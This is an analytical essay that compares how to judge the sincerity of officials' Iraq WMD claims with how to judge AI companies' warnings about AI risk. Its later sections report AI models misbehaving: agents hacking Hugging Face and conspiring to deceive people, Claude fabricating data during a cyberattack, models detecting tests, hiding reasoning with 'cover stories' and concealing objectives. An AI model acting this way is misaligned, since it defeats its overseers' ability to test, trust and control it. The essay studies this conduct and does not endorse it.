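If pressure changed the agencies' judgments, those judgments should have shifted only after the pressure began, and most where the pressure was strongest. Jervis used such comparisons to argue that the agencies made an honest error, mainly by pointing out that they resisted pressure over al-Qaeda.

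The agencies' independence on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda does not prove that they would have been equally firm on its weapons, because the two subjects differed in more than the amount of pressure. The CIA's own later review praised the agency's analysis of the al-Qaeda links but found that its work on weapons relied heavily on information from before late 1998, untested assumptions and technical analysis. The reviewers thought that technical analysis tends to make scattered evidence look like a coherent program. Analysts with good evidence can resist a persistent official more easily than analysts who have little evidence and already half agree with him.

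The centrifuge theory came before the pressure for an invasion, so that pressure can hardly have created it, but the agencies' conclusions about the tubes became firmer later. In March 2002 the CIA told Cheney and others that Iraq "currently may be trying to reconstitute its gas centrifuge program". By the October Estimate, most agencies treated Iraq's pursuit of the tubes as "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear program, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. The technical case had not improved in the meantime, and Energy Department analysts had rejected the theory even more firmly at the end of 2001. Cheney's office was also asking repeatedly for intelligence on the tubes. This is roughly what we would expect to see if pressure had raised the agencies' confidence, though the reports about uranium from Niger also arrived in this period and affected some analysts.

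The Niger reports were largely why the Energy Department's representative agreed with the Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, despite doubting the evidence from the tubes. Many CIA analysts relied on the tubes and doubted the Niger reports. The two agencies could endorse the same conclusion even though each doubted much of the other's evidence. A policymaker who read only the conclusion would have thought the agencies were confirming each other.

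The timing of the public statements also raises suspicion. The Carnegie Endowment found that official statements became much more alarming and certain from mid-2002, though no new concrete evidence had been made public by then. This shift is better evidence of a campaign to win support for war than of pressure on analysts, because officials could sound more certain without changing any intelligence report.

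### Reactions to contrary evidence

Someone who sincerely wants to know whether a claim is true should become less sure when a good test fails to support it. The UN inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 were such a test.

At the Nasser metal factory in Baghdad, IAEA inspectors found 13,000 finished rockets made from the disputed type of tube. Iraqi engineers said they had been trying to buy more tubes because their supply was running low, and that they wanted greater precision to make the rockets more accurate. Design documents and purchase records supported their account. Iraq wanted the tubes coated because thousands of uncoated ones had corroded in outdoor storage. The inspectors found no trace of a secret centrifuge program.

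American experts also found evidence against the centrifuge theory. According to a press account reposted by CASI, specialists from the national laboratories reported in December 2002 that Iraq was copying an Italian rocket, the Medusa 81, whose alloy and dimensions matched those of the tubes. Defense Department rocket engineers told CIA analysts who asked about the tubes that they were perfectly usable for rockets. One engineer later complained that the analysts had "an agenda" and were trying "to bias us", which the agency denied.

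On 22 January 2003 Joe flew to Vienna to argue his case to the IAEA. It went badly, and one participant remembered people being "embarrassed and disgusted". Two days later The Washington Post (2003) reported that the inspectors were increasingly confident the tubes had never been meant for enriching uranium. On 27 January the IAEA told the Security Council that the tubes appeared consistent with Iraq's explanation and, unless modified, would not suit centrifuges.

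In his State of the Union address the next night, Bush said that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production". He did not mention the IAEA's finding. An official who had helped check the speech told the Times that the White House thought the inspectors had studied only older tubes, although officials in Vienna and Washington said the inspectors had studied both kinds. The official also said that the White House chose the word "suitable" to reflect the Energy Department's doubts, since the word did not assert that Iraq was using the tubes in centrifuges.

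That defense means that somebody knew about the doubts and chose wording that was defensible but would leave most listeners unaware of them, which was at least concealment. It was a lie by Mearsheimer's definition only if the people responsible knew or suspected that the tubes were not for centrifuges, and at the time the CIA was still telling them that the tubes were.

The White House's private view of the case is more damaging. In January, officials helping to draft Powell's speech told the intelligence agencies that they thought "the nuclear case was weak". According to the Times, the White House then looked for new arguments to support the claim instead of dropping it or saying openly that the evidence was thin, and Myers asked the agencies for more evidence beyond the tubes. This shows that some officials knew the public case was stronger than the private one, but not that anyone thought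 the nuclear program was fictional, since a person can believe something and still recognize that his evidence for it is weak.

The agencies did not reconsider their judgments about chemical and biological weapons either. Besides the failed inspections, they had reports from Iraq's foreign minister and from Iraqi scientists whom the CIA had secretly approached. Prados writes that the minister and the scientists denied the weapons existed and that the agencies largely discounted their denials.

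Sincere analysts could do this because they took denials and failed searches as signs of concealment. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts assessing the tubes had "erected a theory that almost could not be disproved". They treated every failed search as equally probable whether or not Iraq had weapons.

That was a mistake, and another hypothetical calculation shows how large it could be. Western agencies had given the inspectors about three dozen sites to search. Suppose that if Iraq had weapons, each search independently had only a 5 percent chance of finding them. The chance of 36 failures in a row would then be 0.95 to the 36th power, or about 16 percent. If Iraq had no weapons, every search was certain to fail. After 36 failures, an analyst who had been 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons should have been about 59 percent sure. One who had been 99 percent sure should still have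 been about 94 percent sure.

The searches were not really independent, because all of them would have failed if Iraq had moved everything out of reach before the inspectors arrived. So an honest analyst could have ended up more confident than this that Iraq had weapons, but should still have become somewhat less sure. There is little sign that the agencies did. Their failure to reconsider is good evidence of rigid thinking, and perhaps of fear of displeasing leaders who had chosen war. It does not distinguish well between an honest leader and a lying one, because a convinced leader would have explained the failed searches away and a dishonest one would have ignored them.

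The surprise that Jervis found throughout the agencies after the invasion is more useful for judging whether analysts and officials believed Iraq had the weapons. Mauroni writes that Rumsfeld was also clearly worried in 2003 that nobody was finding the stockpiles, because he knew it would be a political problem. If Rumsfeld had known before the war that there were none, he should have foreseen the problem and prepared an explanation. It is hard to believe that hundreds of analysts and officials were all pretending to be surprised, though an individual liar might have been.

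Some defenders changed the claim after the search for weapons failed. At a U.S. Senate hearing in early 2004, a senator acknowledged that David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, had found no large stockpiles, but stressed Kay's evidence of research programs and of Saddam's intention to pursue weapons. Those were reasonable to investigate, but Cheney had said there was no doubt that Iraq already had the weapons.

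Surprise cannot show that anyone's public certainty was honest, since an official who had privately felt a little doubt would have been surprised too.

### Later testimony

Officials who defend themselves after the event, as many did in Leffler's interviews, would say much the same whether or not they had lied, so their testimony is little evidence either way unless documents from the time support it.

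Testimony about the tubes is more credible when it hurts the speaker. Rice's admission that she knew of a dispute before she said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear programs is believable because it made her look worse. Her statement that she did not know what the dispute was about deserves less trust because it helped her defend herself, but it could still be true. Two unnamed senior officials told the Times that she first learned of the theory that the tubes were for rockets soon after the broadcast, though they may have wanted to protect her.

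Tenet's account is similarly mixed. He said he had made it clear to the White House that the case for a nuclear program was weaker than the case for chemical and biological weapons. This claim served his own interest, because it moved some of the blame to the politicians. But a senior administration official, speaking against the administration's interest, told the Times that people at the White House had understood all along that the nuclear evidence was piecemeal and weaker than the evidence for other weapons.

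## Whether similar evidence exists for claims about AI risk

Critics who say the dangers of AI are exaggerated mostly accuse executives and researchers at AI companies. They say these people frighten the public with talk of catastrophe to gain money, status or convenient regulation. As with Iraq, being wrong about a danger doesn't make a speaker dishonest, but lying about how sure he is does, even if he is right about the danger.

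### The accusation and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused three rivals of fear-mongering in October 2023: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he said they were attempting "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain. He feared a few companies would end up controlling AI.

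Two years later, the charge came from the White House. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Donald Trump's AI adviser, responded on 14 October 2025. He said Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

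Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune (2026) described the alleged scheme, in which Anthropic would scare the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The rules would drive out startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

LeCun was especially worried about threats to open models, which Meta had long released. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI, Claude, in a cyberattack with almost no human oversight. When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of stoking fear with questionable studies, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. In June 2026 he said such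 companies were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman had supported it. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, also quotes Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

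Trump meant this as mockery, but it is a fairly good argument that the executives are sincere, since people rarely ask for rules that would ruin them unless they are worried about something. It also conflicts with Sacks's theory, in which regulation would make Anthropic richer. Both men could be right only if Anthropic wants mild rules that hurt its competitors and doesn't expect harsh ones.

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a statement rebutting what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but Fortune (2025) pointed out that his firm had invested in it.

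The critics have financial interests too. Strict rules might hurt the startups that venture capitalists fund. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks of AI overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. These interests don't settle who is right. A company can profit from a rule that its leaders sincerely think is necessary, so even if Anthropic would benefit from regulation, that is only weak evidence that it made up the reasons for it.

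### The opposite accusation

In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of overstating the safety of its technology. They alleged that it had misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing and had undermined safety in pursuit of profit, according to AP's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Most of the allegations concern harm to users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, but the states also complained about AI agents that had hacked into other companies. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

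Seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so officials of Trump's own party were suing over the kind of danger he had called a hoax a month earlier. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. It also said it was reviewing misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their makers' intentions, and had found nothing close to the July incident in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

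The two accusations are compatible. A company might exaggerate a distant catastrophe, which makes its product sound powerful, while playing down harms its customers could sue over. Bush's officials had less reason to do both, because they wanted the public to fear Iraq and were not selling the weapons they warned about.

The seven kinds of evidence that helped with Iraq are unevenly available here:

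| Kind of evidence | Does it exist for AI? | What there is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public statements and what the speakers knew | In part | Published reports and a share prospectus, but little on what each executive had read |
| Internal documents | In part | OpenAI e-mails and messages from a lawsuit |
| Conduct | Yes | Resignations and forfeited shares, but also continued building |
| Judgments by outsiders | Yes | Surveys of researchers and an international scientific report |
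| Where and when pressure worked | In part | Companies and dates to compare, but several explanations fit |
| Reactions to contrary evidence | In part | Some forecasters have changed their dates |
| Later testimony | In part | Current and former staff have spoken, mostly not under oath |

### Public statements and what the companies knew

Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the closest thing to an official estimate of the danger. The company filed it on 26 October 2026, according to its cover. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells, and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern.

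Some of the warnings are quite specific. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they were aligned "may decline as a result". It also said its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work.

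These warnings broadly match what Amodei says in public. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. But a prospectus is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because the law requires companies to tell investors about risks and lawyers tend to list everything. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages are risk factors, including ordinary worries such as losing key staff.

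Suppose Anthropic had a 95 percent chance of mentioning existential risk if Amodei believed in it. If he did not, the chance might still be 85 percent, because leaving it out after years of public warnings would have invited lawsuits. With these invented numbers, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so someone who began at even odds on his sincerity would end at about 53 percent.

Readers also disagree about whether the prospectus is alarming. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. But the AI safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and plays down the danger "quite a lot". If he is right, Anthropic sounded less worried when it was asking investors for money, which fits badly with the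 idea that it spreads fear to raise its value.

Claims about things that have already happened are easier to check. In its report on the November 2025 cyberattack, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, which hindered the hackers. The CIA left such caveats out of its public paper on Iraq. But Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The mistake made the attack sound more frightening, though the quick public correction suggests carelessness more than deceit.

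Outsiders could not check much of the rest. One security consultant, quoted by The Stack, complained that the report did not give defenders a single "indicator of compromise", a technical trace that would let them recognize the attack. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding this information, as governments sometimes do with intelligence.

The hardest thing to find out is what a particular executive had been told before he spoke. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may learn some of this. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of about 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Investigators could then compare the marketing with the incident reports. But the inquiry is about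 harm to consumers, so they will probably look harder for dangers the companies hid than for dangers they exaggerated. Pillar complained of a similarly one-sided search by officials who only ever asked analysts to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

### Internal documents

The largest set of private papers comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk alleged that Altman "stole a charity" by turning it into a business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, Semafor reported. The jurors never considered whether the founders had broken their promises, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains, so the verdict does not clear anyone of bad faith.

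The trial did bring out e-mails, text messages and diary entries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk had already filed some of the most useful e-mails with the court in 2024. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that the organization's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

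Like Rumsfeld's and Wolfowitz's memos of September 2001, these e-mails date from before the writers needed an excuse. OpenAI had no product to advertise in 2017 and little reason to want regulation. But Musk was already known for fearing AI, and the founders wanted his money, so they might have stressed dangers they knew he cared about. Sutskever's e-mail is the stronger evidence because he also told Musk that the structure Musk wanted could make Musk the dictator, which was unlikely to please a donor.

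Even so, someone who feared that one person would control a powerful AI did not necessarily fear that the AI would escape everyone's control. Altman's views in 2015 are also poor evidence of whether he believes each warning he gives now, when OpenAI is preparing to sell shares. At the trial, each side accused the other of not caring enough about AI safety, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but both had an obvious reason to say so.

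No comparable trial has examined what Anthropic's leaders told one another about the danger. An internal message in which they admitted they did not believe their own warnings would be very strong evidence against them. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that they were sincere, since most of the company's messages remain private.

### Conduct

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He left after four months, two months before his shares would have become his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Someone who privately thought the danger was invented would have had little reason to give up shares in a company about to go public.

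Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. This hardly makes him less credible, because his warning was about the whole industry and might have lowered the value of those shares too. He gained attention from his resignation post, which drew more than 115 million views, but he could have resigned two months later, gained the same attention, and kept the shares he lost by leaving when he did.

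Most of his colleagues kept building AI. Many critics consider this the best evidence against the companies, because someone who thought a technology had a 10 to 25 percent chance of killing everyone should presumably stop making it. The usual reply is that others would build it anyway and take less care. Altman made roughly this argument in his private 2015 email, so he didn't invent it later to excuse the profits.

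An executive who believes AI is dangerous and accepts that argument would keep building, but so would one who is lying about the danger, so continued building is weak evidence of what an executive believes. It may be better evidence of how much he wants to win. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that its staff sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

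The companies' other choices are mixed. In early September 2026, shortly before it filed its prospectus, Anthropic said its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some users would also see about 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. The percentages alone don't show whether Anthropic is contradicting its warnings about AI-made weapons or has learned to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones. OpenAI, meanwhile, warned that the safeguards on its new model might stop legitimate work by mistake.

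Anthropic has also accepted some losses. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in October. This is good evidence that its leaders will give up business for a principle, but the principle concerned what people do with AI, and a company could hold it without believing that AI might take over.

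Amodei's call for slower development would be more convincing if Anthropic slowed down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't do so, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself. A limit on everyone would hurt Anthropic much less than a limit on itself. Calling for a limit on everyone therefore fits Sacks's theory, but a company frightened of AI would also want one if it thought that stopping alone would just put someone else in the lead.

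### Judgments by outsiders

People with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions, which suggests that someone can fear AI without a profit motive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace and colleagues in January 2024, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more. Amodei's estimate is therefore higher than the typical researcher's but not outlandish.

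The survey is weaker evidence than its number of respondents suggests. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The respondents had also read many of the same arguments, so their answers are not thousands of independent judgments. The foreign intelligence services Jervis discusses had the same problem, since they shared information about Iraq.

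The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, produced by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. It found that experts disagreed widely about how likely people were to lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

That disagreement is evidence against the claim that catastrophe is certain, but not against Clark's statement that he is "deeply afraid" or Amodei's range. Like the views of French intelligence, it is nearly useless for deciding whether a particular speaker means what he says.

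### Where and when pressure worked

If people warn about AI risk for money, the warnings should come mainly from those who profit from them, and should grow stronger when there is more profit to be made. Jervis made comparisons like this to find out whether the White House had pressured the CIA.

Huang and LeCun both worked for companies that make or use AI, and both played down the danger, so working in the industry does not make everyone an alarmist. But this fits the theory of regulatory capture as well as it fits sincere disagreement, because what each man said followed from his theory of the danger and also suited his employer. Strict rules might help Anthropic against smaller competitors, but they would hurt a company that sells chips to everyone or gives its models away.

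The dates are more useful, because Altman and Sutskever were writing about the power of AI years before they had much money to protect. If Anthropic's leaders thought fear of AI would raise the price of its shares, they should have stressed the dangers most in the prospectus for its share sale. Mowshowitz saw the reverse, and thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. But securities lawyers write cautiously whatever their clients believe, so the change of tone is only modest evidence that the leaders weren't using fear to raise money.

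Pressure inside the companies seems to favor reassurance over warnings. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Fortune describes similar pressure from outside the companies, where a critic named Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had fed public hostility to AI and to data centers. If warnings make data centers harder to build, using them to win favorable regulation would hurt the companies' own business.

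An executive might still think the benefit outweighed the drawbacks. To test this properly, someone would have to compare many speakers' statements before and after their interests changed, for example when they joined a company, sold their shares or retired. Coxon's case is a start, because he had no Anthropic shares to protect when he spoke and was as alarmed as anyone still at the company. But he spoke out because he was alarmed, so he can't be treated as representative of everyone who leaves.

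### Reactions to contrary evidence

A sincere forecaster should revise his forecast when events go against it, and Daniel Kokotajlo did. He left OpenAI in 2024 and risked his shares in the company by refusing to promise not to criticize it. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. That November, he wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected the most advanced AI around 2030. The revision made his warning less dramatic, which is some evidence that he was trying to be right.

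Intelligence analysts took the failed searches in Iraq as a sign that the weapons were well hidden. People who fear AI can fall into the same reasoning. Coxon said it was now "just a daily fact" of working with AI models that they can detect when someone is testing them. If so, a model might behave well in a test because it is safe or because it has detected the test.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous. If a test would catch a dangerous model half the time, a clean result should lower his estimate to about 33 percent. If the model usually recognizes tests, and the test would catch a dangerous one only 5 percent of the time, a clean result should lower his estimate only to about 49 percent, and he could run many such tests and still be almost as worried.

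That reasoning is valid if the model recognizes tests. Analysts in 2002 had a similar excuse but relied on it too heavily. Unlike them, AI researchers can study the concealment itself. People familiar with internal work at the companies told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading "cover story". Outsiders cannot check this for unreleased models. But a researcher who said in advance which result would reassure him would be in a much better position than the CIA was.

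Skeptics face the same test. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could break into a real company. The Associated Press story describes a series of such hacks, in which agents conspired to deceive people. Trump called the danger a hoax two months after the attack. He could reasonably have said that a hack is far from human extinction, but calling the whole worry a hoax suggests that the incidents had not changed his mind.

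### Later testimony

After the invasion of Iraq, officials knew there were no weapons and had to explain their earlier claims. Nobody is in that position over AI catastrophe, because the predicted disaster has not happened and the time predicted for it has not passed. The nearest equivalent is testimony from AI company insiders.

In November 2026 Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Mills based the report on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

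Employees who say their company's best product is too dangerous to sell are speaking against their financial interest, at least if they hold shares. That makes them more believable than an executive who tells an interviewer how powerful his product is. But these employees were anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many of them worked at each company or had seen the tests themselves. They may also have been more worried than colleagues who did not talk to a reporter.

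OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. These replies are consistent with sincere concern, but a company accused of recklessness would say much the same if it cared only about its reputation.

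Some employees have expressed their fears publicly under their own names. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied to Coxon's resignation that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This is strong testimony because Hubinger still worked there and was admitting a failure in his own field. If Anthropic were using fear to advertise itself as the safe company, it would be unlikely to want its head of alignment science to say it had no plan.

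Little of this evidence was given under oath. The Musk trial included hours of testimony about Altman's honesty, but the case was decided on a question of dates. The FTC has demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, without naming them. If the FTC ever publishes that testimony, it would be stronger evidence than interviews, since lying to investigators is a crime.

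### Forecasts, secrecy and the number of speakers

Inspectors and soldiers could search for Iraq's weapons, but many claims about AI concern the future, and speakers often give a probability or say only that something "could" happen. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Humanity's survival past 2030 would not show that he was wrong, let alone that he was lying.

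Waiting to see what happens also does little to settle disagreements about probabilities. Suppose one person says there is a 25 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity by a certain date, and another says 1 percent. If the date passes safely, the first person had given that outcome a 75 percent chance and the second 99 percent, so the result favors the second person by a ratio of only about 1.3. A disaster would favor the first person by a ratio of 25, but no one would be alive to hold an inquiry.

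A speaker who privately put the risk from AI at 1 percent and publicly said 25 percent would be lying in the same way as an official who claimed more certainty about Iraq than he had, but only a private record could expose him. Lawyers for the share sales faced a milder version of this problem. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how they would word the risk, and noted that one of Coxon's colleagues had put the odds of extinction at more than 10 percent.

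Claims with near dates are easier to judge. Amodei wrote on 12 September 2026 that he worried a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. By September 2027 researchers should have a much better idea whether agents can do anything like that. If they plainly can't, Amodei will have described a danger as closer than it was, the kind of mistake Jervis saw in the British and American case for war. He would have lied only if he had expected it to take longer, and he hedged his claim with "could be capable".

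Disagreement among experts about AI is much harder to conceal than disagreement about Iraq's weapons was. The State Department's doubts about Iraq's nuclear program were classified, so voters could not weigh them before the war. LeCun and Huang can publish their doubts about AI, and anyone can try the models that companies have released.

This difference is shrinking for the most advanced models. According to Mills, both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The public has seen some of what these models can do, including an unreleased Claude model's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone can check a proof, but it shows only how capable a model is, not whether it would obey its makers. To judge that, outsiders depend on what the companies and their staff choose to say, much as voters in 2002 depended on what the White House chose to declassify.

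Claims about AI risk also come from many more speakers, who disagree with one another. The case for war came mainly from a few officials in two governments who had access to much of the same intelligence. Warnings about AI come from rival executives, their employees, people who have quit, academics and now state attorneys general. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together in 2023, but they run different companies with different interests. If an e-mail showed Altman dismissing the danger, it would not be evidence that Hassabis or Amodei was insincere.

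The same applies to evidence in the speakers' favor. Coxon lost his shares, so it is reasonable to believe he is afraid. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" in the danger and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His account of his colleagues is useful evidence, because a researcher at Anthropic might have noticed if their fear were only a slogan. But he had been there for four months, and nothing he told Mills suggests that he knew what Amodei thought in private. Coxon would have been about as likely to resign whether Amodei believed all of his own warnings or only half of them.
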